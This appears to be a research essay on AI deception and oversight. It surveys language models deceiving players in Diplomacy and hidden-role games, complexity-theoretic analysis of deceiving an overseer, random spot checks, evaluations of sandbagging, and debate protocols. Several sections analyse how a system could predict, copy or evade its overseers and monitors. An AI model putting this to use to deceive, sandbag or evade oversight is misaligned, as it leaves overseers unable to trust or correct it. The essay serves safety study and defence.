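Meta's program Cicero combined a language model with a planning system, and its developers trained it to write messages that matched the moves it was planning. In 2022 it played 40 games of Diplomacy in an anonymous online league. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and it ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than one game.

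Peter Park and colleagues later showed that Cicero had nonetheless deceived other players, as Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) recount in *Four Bridges*. In one of Park's examples, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea, then told England that it would help defend that sea. Cicero told the two players incompatible things, so this case differs from one in which a message matches the plan when written but misleads because the plan later changes.

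General language models can now play Diplomacy without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), several models broke between 60% and 78% of their promises to support another player or join an attack, but kept promises of neutrality and defence more often. These rates somewhat overstate deliberate deception, because a player may promise something sincerely and then find a better move.

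### Language models in hidden-role games

In hidden-role games such as Werewolf, Mafia and Avalon, a few players secretly work against the majority, who try to identify them through discussion. *Hidden-Role Games* (2023) shows that, with a fixed number of players, computing how well the majority can do is NP-hard if players cannot talk in private. The problem is hard for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy if the hidden team also cannot coordinate.

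The same work compares the majority's chances when roles are secret and when they are public. In the worst case, the majority's chance with secret roles is its chance with public roles divided by the number of possible hidden teams. With seven players and two traitors, there are 21 possible pairs, and the majority may have no better strategy than guessing one of them at the start.

Casey and colleagues designed a simpler game to see whether models deceive without being told to. Four agents choose among three food rooms and a "death room". An agent alone in a food room scores 2 points, two agents in the same food room score 1 each, and larger groups score nothing. An agent in the death room loses a point. One agent knows which room is the death room, and the others do not know that anyone knows. The agents have 35 seconds to talk, then another 35 seconds in which they can also commit to a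 room.

Across 392 games, eight frontier models deceived the others 73% of the time when they had the secret. The rate ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Casey and colleagues define deception broadly, to include staying silent while another agent heads for the death room. Grok mostly did this, while Opus and Fable usually proposed the death room to another agent.

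This deception made little difference to the results. The informed agent got a food room to itself in 91% of games, about as often when it was honest as when it was deceptive. At least one other agent entered the death room in 94% of games, and the figure was still 81% when the informed agent named the room outright. This was partly because agents often doubted honest warnings. Those who voiced doubts entered the death room 44% of the time, compared with 21% for those who did not.

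Casey and colleagues found a much larger effect when they told all four agents that one of them had the information. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. When the informed agent behaved honestly, another agent entered the death room in one of 229 games, compared with 88% of such games before the change. However, the number of games with outright false statements rose from one to 42, and nearly all of these statements were denials of having the information.

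The game rewards points and labels the information secret, so deception is a reasonable way to play it. The same models may behave differently when used for work. The results are better evidence that models will mislead others when a game gives them a reason to than of how skilfully they do it.

### Detecting the deceivers

Only a few studies compare AI deceivers with human ones. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao and Vats, 2026) compares 35 simulated games of Mafia between copies of GPT-4o with 28 games between people. Another model, GPT-4 Turbo, read the transcripts without the roles and tried to identify the mafia. It was less accurate on the AI games. This suggests that the AI mafia hid their roles better, but the innocent players in those games were also AI and may have given the detector fewer clues. Both models are now much weaker than the best available.

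Success is difficult to measure in general. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026), which analyses language models playing Werewolf in Chinese, notes that a player's role does not establish whether any particular statement is false, since a werewolf tells the truth much of the time. *RogueAI* (2026) notes that most of these studies have AI systems deceive one another, so they do not show how well people would detect the deception.

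Better training material might help deception detectors. *AVCORP* (2026) classifies deceivers' tactics and adds written reasoning about what players believe about one another's beliefs, so that detectors can learn from both.

Models may soon get much better at playing both sides of these games. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) trains models on Werewolves and two similar games, using wins and losses as the training signal. A model on the hidden side is therefore rewarded for whatever misleads the other players, whether or not anyone told it to lie.

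### Records, evidence and suspicion

*Lies We Can See* (2026) notes that researchers can observe and score every deceptive act in a hidden-role game because its rules are closed. The same rules remove most of the ways people catch liars outside a game, such as searching a suspect's files or calling a witness. In poker, a player who folds usually never sees the cards that would have exposed a bluff, and a player caught bluffing loses one pot and gets a new hand.

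Most of these games also start over each time, so a player bluffing in Kuhn poker doesn't have to stay consistent with earlier deals. But an overseer can keep logs for months, compare what a system said on different occasions and check its claims against the outside world. A deceptive system then has to stay consistent with a growing record, part of which it may never have seen.

But the games also give the deceived side an advantage that an overseer may lack. Everyone at a poker table knows that bluffing is allowed and which cards an opponent could hold. The agents in the first version of the room game did not know that there was a secret, and telling them that there was one protected them far better than their own suspicions had. An overseer who does not know what a system might be hiding is more like those agents than like a poker player.

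## Deceiving a human overseer with limited time and memory

Most theorems about games concern a player who must beat every possible opponent. An AI system trying to deceive its overseers would only have to fool one person or team with particular habits and a limited memory. That is a much easier problem, though less so if the system does not know its overseer well.

### An overseer whose replies are known

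Suppose a system sends m messages, and the overseer answers each one except the last with a question. A fixed rule then decides from the record whether to accept the system's final claim. Let W be a fast test of whether the rule accepts the claim and the claim is false. If the overseer might ask anything, the statement that the system is certain to succeed has the form

∃a₁ ∀b₁ ∃a₂ ∀b₂ … ∃aₘ W(a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂, …, aₘ),

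where the a's are messages and the b's are questions. This is the formula game between Tara and Fred again, and deciding such statements is PSPACE-complete if m can grow with the input.

Now suppose the overseer picks each question by a fast, deterministic procedure f, and the system knows f. The first question is b₁ = f(a₁), the second is b₂ = f(a₁, b₁, a₂), and so on. The system can compute every question in advance, so "for every" drops out:

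∃a₁ ∃a₂ … ∃aₘ W(a₁, f(a₁), a₂, …, aₘ).

The list of messages is now a short certificate that anyone can check by running f and then W, so the problem is in NP. It can still be NP-complete, for example if the rule accepts only messages that satisfy a difficult formula. But the search for a mathematical proof of limited length is also in NP, so deception is no longer in a higher complexity class than science.

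The argument needs a fast way to test whether a claim is false, which some false claims lack. If the system falsely claims that a formula has no solution, a single solution disproves the claim. But if it falsely claims that a formula has a solution, disproving the claim means ruling out every setting of the variables, and the problem moves to level 2 of the polynomial hierarchy.

We also can't tell from a problem's complexity class whether a successful deception exists. An overseer who accepts that a Sudoku has a solution only when shown a correctly filled grid, and who checks the grid properly, can't be fooled about it, however much computing power the deceiver has. The designer of a more complicated checking procedure would want to know that no message can make it accept a false claim. This has to hold for every possible message, so it is as hard to certify as the fact that a formula has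 no solution.

### An overseer with few states

A best response is easy to find if the overseer's behaviour depends on only a few internal states. Game theorists model such a player as a finite automaton, a machine whose current state determines its move and whose next state depends on the other player's move. The standard example comes from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, use these payoffs:

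| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 each | Player 0, opponent 4 |
| Player defects | Player 4, opponent 0 | 1 each |

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is better whatever the opponent does, but in a repeated game the opponent can reward or punish earlier moves. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. *Learn Your Opponent's Strategy (in Polynomial Time)!* (Mor, Goldman and Rosenschein, 1996) draws it as an automaton with two states, "about to cooperate" and "about to defect".

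Dynamic programming finds the best response, as it did for the chemist's crystal. Let C(t) and D(t) be the most the player can earn in the last t rounds when the opponent is about to cooperate or defect. Then

C(t) = max(3 + C(t − 1), 4 + D(t − 1))

D(t) = max(0 + C(t − 1), 1 + D(t − 1)).

In each line, the first option is to cooperate and the second is to defect. Starting from C(0) = D(0) = 0, the values are:

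| Rounds left | Opponent about to cooperate | Opponent about to defect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, by defecting | 1, by defecting |
| 2 | 7, by cooperating | 4, by cooperating |
| 3 | 10, by cooperating | 7, by cooperating |
| 4 | 13, by cooperating | 10, by cooperating |

The best response is to cooperate until the last round and then defect. Over ten rounds it earns 31 points, while constant cooperation earns 30 and constant defection 13. The calculation compares two moves in two states for each round, so 100 rounds take 400 small steps, whereas an exhaustive search would have to try 2¹⁰⁰ sequences of moves. The example also shows why good behaviour is weak evidence about a player's strategy, since the best response is identical to constant cooperation for the first nine of the ten rounds.

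If the game never ends, the player only has to find the cycle of moves with the highest average payoff. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating forever earns 3 per round, alternating between the two moves earns an average of 2, and defecting forever earns 1. Freund, Kearns and colleagues (1995) point out in *Efficient Algorithms for Learning to Play Repeated Games Against Computationally Bounded Adversaries* that the method still works when the opponent's move in each state is random, as long as the player knows the probabilities.

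The number of states can grow quickly with the opponent's memory. An opponent who remembers the last k rounds of the prisoner's dilemma can have 4ᵏ states, which is about a million for k = 10 and about 10³⁰ for k = 50. *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* (2019) cites a result that the best response to such an opponent never requires a longer memory than the opponent's, but this doesn't reduce the number of states.

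Groups of overseers are harder to deceive because the number of joint states grows exponentially with the size of the group. Thirty reviewers with two states each, for example, have about a billion joint states. Gilboa (1988), in *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games*, found that computing a best response to known automata takes polynomial time when the number of players is fixed, but is difficult otherwise.

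Randomness that the player cannot see has a larger effect. Freund and his coauthors also studied automata that change state at random while the player sees only their moves, which gives the player a planning problem with hidden states. Even when the player knows the whole automaton, estimating the best possible payoff to within about 1/√n, where n is the number of states, is PSPACE-complete. In the worst case, a known overseer whose attention drifts at random can therefore be as hard to plan against as a perfect opponent, even if the overseer is neither clever nor suspicious.

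### An overseer who changes methods

Real overseers revise their methods after something goes wrong. Suppose the overseer follows a known procedure, may replace it r times with any other fast procedure of limited length, and announces each replacement. Between replacements the system can compute every reply as before, so only the replacements themselves need a "for every". The statement that the system can always succeed starts with a plan, and each replacement adds one "for every" and one new plan. It has 2r + 1 blocks:

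| Revisions | Blocks | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | NP |
| 1 | 3 | Level 3 of the polynomial hierarchy |
| 5 | 11 | Level 11 |
| As many as there are messages | Grows with the input | PSPACE |

When the overseer reviews a policy only once a year, the quantifier depth is small no matter how many messages pass between reviews. If P equalled NP, every row except the last would be easy. Revising the policy after every message makes the problem as hard as the formula game, but only if the system can't predict the revisions. If the system knows the update rule, that rule is part of f and the problem is back in NP.

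### Learning about an unknown overseer

So far the system has known how its overseer behaves. It may instead have a list of candidates and not know which one it faces. Ben-Porath (1990), in *The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games*, showed that finding a best response is then no longer polynomial in general, though it is if the number of candidates is known in advance. A straightforward method has to follow all the candidates at once, so three candidates of ten states each give 1,000 combinations of states to consider, and thirty give 10³⁰.

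Without a list, the player has to experiment. Fortnow and Whang describe an opponent that works like a combination lock. It defects in every round until the player makes a particular sequence of moves, then cooperates for as long as the player defects. The player earns at most 1 point a round before finding the sequence and 4 points a round afterwards. An automaton with n states can hold a sequence of n − 1 moves, and however the player searches, there is a sequence they will not find in the first 2ⁿ⁻¹ rounds. With 31 states, that is over a billion rounds.

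Other opponents are much easier to learn:

- In matching pennies, where a player wins by making the same choice as the opponent, Fortnow and Whang's learner needs only polynomially many rounds against any automaton. The player can earn the maximum whatever the opponent chooses, so it only has to predict the next move, and every wrong prediction gives it information.
- Freund and colleagues give a fast learner for any repeated game against automata that have no hard-to-reach states, which rules out combination locks.
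- Mor and colleagues consider the simplest automata that enforce a given split of the payoffs. There are fewer than 24Q³ of these with up to Q states, or 192,000 for Q = 20, so a learner can go through them all.
- *Strategic Best-Response Learning in Multiagent Systems* (2012) reduces learning against any opponent with a limited memory to learning in a Markov decision process.

In these cases the learner loses some points for a wrong move, and the game goes on. Fortnow and Whang call a strategy "vengeful" if it can punish a player forever for an early move. No learner can do well against every vengeful opponent, because the move that reveals what the opponent punishes may also trigger the punishment. Fortnow and Whang therefore allow a grace period, and compare the learner only with strategies that made the same opening moves. A system would not get a grace period if its overseers shut it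 down after the first proven lie.

Suppose a system must choose between two options 20 times, and the right option each time is random and depends on the overseer's unknown habits.

| What happens after a mistake | Result |
|---|---|
| The system notices at once and corrects it | At most 20 mistakes |
| The system finds out at the end and starts again | Up to about a million attempts |
| The game ends | Success about once in a million |

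More computing power does not help in the last row, because the system has no information to compute from, but prior knowledge would. A system that guessed each choice with 95% accuracy would get all 20 right 36% of the time, and one with 99% accuracy would do so 82% of the time. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so its guesses start out better than chance. The theorems do not settle how accurately it could predict a particular overseer, which would have to be measured.

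An adversary that can practice against a copy of its opponent avoids the penalty for failed attempts. The adversary that beat KataGo lost many games to a frozen copy before it learned to win, and those losses did it no harm. A human overseer is hard to copy, but an automatic monitor is a program and is easier to copy. A secret key can protect such a monitor to some extent. Freund and colleagues note that a modest circuit can compute a pseudo-random function of the recent moves, which looks like coin tossing to any fast observer without the key. An efficient learner should not be expected to predict such an opponent. This protection depends on cryptographic assumptions and lasts only while the key stays secret.

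### Opponents with no computable best response

When a game never ends and the opponent can be any program, there may be a best response that no program can play. Knoblauch proved this in *Computable Strategies for Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1994) for players who want a high long-run average payoff. Nachbar and Zame proved a similar result in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* for games in which later rounds count for less.

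The construction that follows is a case of the one given by Dargaj and Simonsen (2020), in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies*. Number all computer programs 1, 2, 3 and so on. The opponent cooperates as long as the player does, except that rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on are tests. The right move in round 2ᵗ depends on program t:

- If program t, run on its own number, stops with output 0, the player should cooperate.
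- If it stops with any other output, the player should defect.
- If it never stops, either move will do.

The opponent does not know the right answers when it sets the tests. It runs the programs for longer and longer as the game goes on. When a program stops, the opponent looks up the player's move in that test and defects forever if it was wrong.

A player who knew all the answers would average 3 points a round, since the tests become too rare to affect the average. A player who fails any test averages at most 1. If some program R passed every test, one could write a program q that takes a number t, works out R's move in test t, and outputs 1 if R cooperates and 0 if R defects. When q runs on its own number, an output of 0 means that R defects in test q, but the rules then require R to cooperate. An output of 1 means that R cooperates, but the rules then require it to defect. Either way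 R fails, so every program eventually fails a test. The same technique separates P from EXPTIME.

Fortnow and Whang strengthened Knoblauch's result by finding an opponent that needs only polynomial time for each move, yet leaves every computable reply well short of the best payoff. Dargaj and Simonsen determined exactly which games allow an opponent against which a best response exists but none is computable. In such games, the player must be able to earn more in some round than the opponent could limit them to. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who can predict the next move always wins the round, so the opponent cannot punish them, and every computable strategy has a computable best response.

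These results apply only to endless games. With a fixed number of rounds, a program can try every sequence of moves against a known opponent. If later rounds count for steadily less, a program can also get as close as it likes to the best payoff, as it can when planning against chance. Human oversight eventually ends, so the theorems do not show that deceiving an overseer is impossible. But real overseers, like the opponent in the proof, can keep a record of the player's answers, go on checking them, and later punish those they could not judge at first.

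### Reasoning about beliefs

Deceiving a person involves keeping track of what they believe, including about the deceiver. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind, and many have suspected that chains such as "she thinks that I think that she knows" make it computationally hard. Van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2018) tested this suspicion mathematically in *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*.

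In their model, a situation is a set of possible worlds, with links showing which worlds each person considers possible. A person believes something if it is true in all the worlds they consider possible. An event also has several possible versions, with similar links. After the event, each pair of an old world and a version that could have happened in it becomes a new world.

A standard test for young children gives a simple example. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a box. In one version of the event Anne moves the marble, and in the other nothing happens. Anne knows which took place, but Sally considers only the second. In the updated model, the marble is in the box, but Sally still believes it is in the basket.

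The problem is to decide whether a statement such as "Sally believes that the marble is in the basket" is true after a given series of events, starting from a given situation. Van de Pol and her coauthors proved that this is PSPACE-complete. They then used parameterized complexity, which measures how the difficulty depends on particular features of the input as well as on its length. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if the explosive growth in solving time depends only on the chosen features, so long inputs are manageable when those features are small.

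The length of the "she thinks that I think" chain turned out not to be such a feature. The problem is already NP-hard for statements about the beliefs of a single person, with no beliefs about beliefs at all. Of the combinations they settled, the one that made the problem tractable was a small number of events together with a small number of versions of each. If there are u events with at most e versions each, the number of worlds grows by a factor of at most eᵘ:

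| Events | Two versions each | Three versions each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 243 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 59,049 |
| 50 | about 10¹⁵ | about 7 × 10²³ |

Both numbers must be limited, because a series of events can be merged into a single large event with eᵘ versions.

Van de Pol and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from reasoning about change in general, not about minds in particular. A chemist following fifty uncertain steps in a reaction faces the same rapid growth in possibilities. Reasoning about other people may still add difficulty, since the PSPACE-hardness proof uses more than one agent and they could show only NP-hardness for a single agent. This resembles the difference between two-player and one-player games. Long chains of belief can also be hard for people for other reasons, such as limited working memory, and several experiments have found that performance drops sharply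 at about the fourth level.

In the model, answers must be exact in every possible case, whereas a deceiver might manage with a rough guess about one person. An overseer who keeps long records has an advantage, however, because a year of logs involves far more events than one conversation.

### Random checks

An overseer with little time can check a few claims chosen at random. Suppose a system submits 100 claims, of which 5 are false, and the overseer picks 10 and checks them thoroughly. For all the false claims to escape, all 5 must be among the 90 that the overseer did not pick. The probability is

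(90 × 89 × 88 × 87 × 86) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.58.

This number does not depend on the system's intelligence or computing power. The system has to submit its claims before the overseer draws the sample, and after that every set of 10 is equally likely. No calculation can predict a fair draw, so the system can change its chances only by changing how many false claims it makes:

| False claims among 100 | 10 checked | 20 checked | 50 checked |
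|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.007 | about 1 in 11 million |

The table gives the probability that every false claim goes undetected. Repetition reduces it further. A system that puts 5 false claims into each of ten such batches, with 10 checks per batch, has about a 0.5% chance of never being caught.

Random checking works badly against a single lie that does great damage. An overseer who checks ten of 100 claims at random will miss a single false one nine times out of ten. To deter a person who simply weighs gains against losses, the penalty for that lie would have to be more than nine times the gain. It is unclear what would count as a penalty for an AI system.

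The calculation also assumes that the overseer recognizes a false claim when checking it. If each check of a false claim succeeds only half the time, the chance that all 5 escape rises from 0.58 to 0.77. If checks never succeed, the chance is 1 however many claims the overseer picks. Random selection therefore protects against a clever system only where the overseer has a reliable test. The overseer can verify an arithmetic result or a quotation in minutes, but may be unable to judge a subtle argument about a new scientific field even after studying it for a whole day.

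### How well people detect lies

People are poor at recognizing lies by listening to the liar. In 2006 Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined studies in which 24,483 people judged whether others were lying, without special equipment or training. The judges were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They recognized 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, since people tend to believe what they hear. Judges with relevant professional experience, such as police officers, did no better than students.

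These rates are of little use for finding rare lies. If a judge with average accuracy heard the 100 claims from the last example, they would suspect about 2 of the 5 false ones and 37 of the 95 true ones. About 6% of the claims they suspected would be false, compared with 5% of all the claims, so an overseer who used these suspicions to decide what to check would do hardly better than one who chose at random.

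In a second analysis in 2008, Bond and DePaulo found that judges differ very little in their ability to detect lies, while speakers differ much more in how believable they seem, whether or not they are lying. The results of such experiments therefore depend more on the speaker than on the judge, which makes picking talented overseers a less promising solution.

In nine studies published in 2023, Bruno Verschuere and colleagues asked people to judge whether written statements, transcripts and interviews were truthful. Those who followed their intuition did no better than chance, but those who considered only how detailed the account was could consistently tell lies from truths. The speakers were human, and there is no reason to assume that this cue also works on text from a language model.

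Outside the laboratory, people rarely catch lies by intuition. Hee Sun Park and colleagues asked students in 2002 how they had discovered a lie they had been told. Most had relied on information from other people, physical evidence or a later confession, and the discovery often came days or more after the lie. The 54% figure is a fair estimate for an overseer who only reads what a system writes, but it is too low for one who can examine files, rerun experiments and wait.

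### Evidence about current models

Whether present AI systems could deceive their developers on a large scale depends on their abilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low for its models as of July 2026. The first step is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Later steps concern the models' aims, which Anthropic judges from its training methods and tests, and the monitoring that might stop a model with bad aims.

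Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), researchers at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave much less weight to the alignment training and safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

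The disagreement is about how much a test can show when the model being tested might be trying to mislead the tester. A model that fails at covert tasks may be unable to do them, or it may have recognized the test and deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its report, which says that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, may realize more often that they are being evaluated, and may change suddenly as they grow. A reply in Anthropic's favour is that sandbagging consistently across many different tests is itself a difficult covert task, so a model too weak to pass the tests could not fake failing them either. This is reasonable for clearly weak models but becomes less convincing as models improve.

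Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, so they checked a written argument and not the models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. METR expects different terms for future reviews.

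If METR is right that models' limited capability is the main protection, that protection will weaken as models get stronger. Random checks and long records can protect against stronger models too, but only if overseers can recognize a false claim when they examine it.

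## A judge who hears two opposing debaters

Some protocols let a checker with little time test claims far too large to verify directly. In the best of these protocols, a liar with unlimited computing power almost never convinces the checker of a false claim.

### Interactive proofs

In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, in which a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a polynomial-time verifier that a statement is true. The verifier may toss coins and exchanges polynomially many messages with the prover. With high probability, the verifier must accept a true statement from an honest prover and reject a false statement from any prover. IP is the class of problems that have such proofs.

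If the verifier did not flip coins, the prover could predict every question, and the class would shrink to NP, as it did when the system could compute the overseer's replies. IP, which allows the coins, equals PSPACE. Carsten Lund, Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan developed the main technique around 1990, and Adi Shamir soon extended it to all of PSPACE. A verifier can therefore learn from an untrusted prover who wins from a given position in generalized Hex.

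Every problem in IP is in PSPACE because the exchange between prover and verifier is a game against chance, like Papadimitriou's coin game. The proof of the converse, that every problem in PSPACE is in IP, uses the sum-check protocol.

### The sum-check protocol

Take g(x, y) = xy + x, and do all arithmetic modulo 97, keeping only the remainder after division by 97. When x and y are each 0 or 1, the four values of g are 0, 0, 1 and 2, so their sum is 3. Anyone can add four numbers, but a function of 100 variables would have 2¹⁰⁰ values to add. The protocol confirms the sum by evaluating g at a single point:

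1. The prover claims that the sum is 3 and sends s₁(x) = g(x, 0) + g(x, 1), which is 3x. The verifier checks that s₁(0) + s₁(1) = 0 + 3 = 3.
2. The verifier draws a random value for x from 0 to 96, say 10. The prover now has to show that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) equals s₁(10), which is 30.
3. The prover sends s₂(y) = g(10, y), which is 10y + 10. The verifier checks that s₂(0) + s₂(1) = 10 + 20 = 30.
4. The verifier draws a random value for y, say 5, and computes g(10, 5) = 60. This matches s₂(5), so the verifier accepts.

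Suppose the prover claims that the sum is 4. The true line 3x would fail the first check, so the prover has to send a different one, such as 2x + 1. Two different lines modulo 97 agree at most at one value, and these agree only at x = 1. If the verifier draws 10 again, the prover has to defend another false claim, that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) is 21. The line y + 10 passes the next check, but it agrees with the true line only at y = 0. If the verifier then draws y = 5, the prover's line gives 15 instead of 60, and the verifier rejects.

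The false sum goes undetected only if one of the two draws hits a point where the lines agree, which has a chance of at most 2/97, or about 2%. As with random inspection, computing power cannot raise this chance, because the prover has to send each line before the draw.

The protocol can also count the solutions of a logical formula. "a and b" becomes ab, "not a" becomes 1 − a, and "a or b" becomes 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). The formula that is true when x and y differ becomes (x + y − xy)(1 − xy). Its values over the four inputs sum to 2, the number of solutions. For a 3-SAT formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses, the verifier would use a prime larger than 2¹⁰⁰ and would then accept a false count with probability below 10⁻²⁷.

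Quantified formulas need one more step because each "for every" can double the degree of the polynomial, as it would in the new SAT algorithms. Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, replacing every higher power of x with x lowers the degree without changing the values at 0 and 1, which are the only ones that matter. The prover sends the simplified polynomial, and an extra random check confirms each replacement.

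### Why debate has two debaters

The sum-check verifier has to evaluate g at values like 10 and 5, which are neither "true" nor "false". It can do this because g is an explicit formula. A person's judgement that a contract is fair is not a formula, so it cannot be evaluated at x = 10.

Theorists model human judgement as an oracle, and IP = PSPACE does not hold for every oracle. Fortnow describes a 2026 result by Adam Bouland and colleagues, who found an oracle for which even some problems that quantum computers solve quickly have no interactive proof. Questioning two provers separately is more powerful. Fortnow, László Babai and Lund proved that it covers all of NEXPTIME, but their proof does not carry over to oracles either.

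In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a procedure in which two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) note that the main theorem about debate, unlike IP = PSPACE, still holds when the judge relies on an oracle.

For the theorem, Irving and colleagues replace the human with a polynomial-time test H. Each statement in the debate then corresponds to a quantifier:

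| Statements | Condition for Alice to win on question q | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) | P |
| Alice's x | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| Alice's x, then Bob's y | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Level 2 of the polynomial hierarchy |
| Polynomially many | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

The debate is the formula game again, with Alice as Tara, Bob as Fred, and the judge H evaluating the plain formula at the end. Because that game is PSPACE-complete, a debate can settle any problem in PSPACE. If both debaters play perfectly, the one with the right answer wins.

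Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are nine primes below 20, when there are eight. She has to divide her total between 0–9 and 10–19, and she says four and five. The four is correct, so Bob disputes the five. She divides those five into two in 10–14 and three in 15–19, and Bob disputes the three. She then has to claim that there are two in 15–17, that there is one in 15–16, and finally that 15 is prime, which the judge can check. For all numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, the debate takes about 100 rounds. The judge does one addition each round and tests one number for primality at the end.

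A judge may need very little time to decide a debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that every problem in PSPACE has a debate in which the number of queries the judge makes grows only as log n.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

The theorem assumes perfect debaters, who may need far more computation than any real system can do. The proposal therefore also relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treated this as an open empirical question.

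Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested debate with human debaters, mostly on physics questions, and found a serious problem. They report in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often build what they call an obfuscated argument, a long argument that both sides know is wrong but in which neither can find the mistake.

RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, gives a simple example. A fast test shows it is not prime, but nobody has published its factors. Suppose Alice claims it is prime. She splits the possible factors into two ranges and says neither contains a factor. Bob knows she is wrong about at least one range, but he can't say which without making progress on factoring the number. If he guesses, Alice splits that range again, and almost every sequence of guesses ends at a number that isn't a factor.

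An honest argument can look the same to the judge as a dishonest one. It may have a million steps, and a dishonest Bob can say that one of them is probably wrong although he can't tell which. Every step the judge examines in the honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in a dishonest one. Barnes and Christiano think an honest debater could deal with the factoring example by explaining why factors are hard to find, but they saw no similar solution for their physics questions.

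Researchers have concluded that if the honest debater can do only polynomial-time work, the judge can trust answers only to problems in MA, a version of NP in which the checker may toss coins. This removes most of the gain from debate, because the many rounds were meant to let the judge decide problems in PSPACE.

### Doubly-efficient debate

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) avoid hidden flaws by making Alice write out her whole argument. In the simplest version, Bob points to one step he considers wrong, and the judge rules on that step alone. An honest debater needs only polynomial time to win, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument.

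One example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study and predicts that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes this, human raters read the study. Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to her prediction.

The method has three main assumptions:

- The argument must be short enough to write out, with steps that people could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that even when an AI's own reasoning is short, a version that people can check may be impossibly long.
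- Both debaters must be able to predict human judgements accurately.
- The conclusion must not be too sensitive to those judgements. If every judgement's probability shifts by at most one percentage point, the conclusion's probability may shift by at most K points.

The number of judgements grows like K². For a fixed K, it is constant but large. With the numbers in the 2023 protocol, K = 1 requires about 20 million samples of human judgement on the disputed step.

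### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a later protocol that lets Alice leave most of her argument unwritten. Alice splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob only has to estimate how likely each one is to be true. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. She scores points only if she gets the direction right, and she scores more when Bob's error is larger.

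Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% probability of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw in the same way one level down, the error falls to 0.01. Alice therefore gains little from a flaw she can't locate, and Bob no longer has to find it.

Bob's computation has to grow only moderately faster than Alice's, but it includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims at each level. For ten subclaims this factor is about a billion, so q has to stay small. An honest Alice must also know the answer to every subclaim she uses, and her argument must be stable, meaning that if each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance, for some small ρ. A majority conclusion that two thirds of the studies support has ρ = 4. If a claim depends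 on all q subclaims being true, ρ = q, and the protocol saves little compared with checking everything.

Even for stable arguments with d levels, an honest Alice is guaranteed an average score of only 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. For ρ = 4 and ten levels, this is about one four-millionth of a point. Training would have to detect this advantage even though a single round can be worth up to one point.

The protocol is safer than it is useful because a false argument loses on average, whether or not it is stable, but some true arguments also lose. The first version of the main theorem was wrong because it used an incorrect definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined the project found the error and fixed it in the 2026 revision.

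A second debater may not be necessary if the conclusion holds even when some judgements are wrong. Chen and colleagues give a protocol with one prover for computations whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers change. If that fraction is 1%, the judge needs on the order of 100 spot checks. The protocol assumes that the prover can't break certain cryptography. Asking several people each question and taking the majority answer could make some tasks robust enough.

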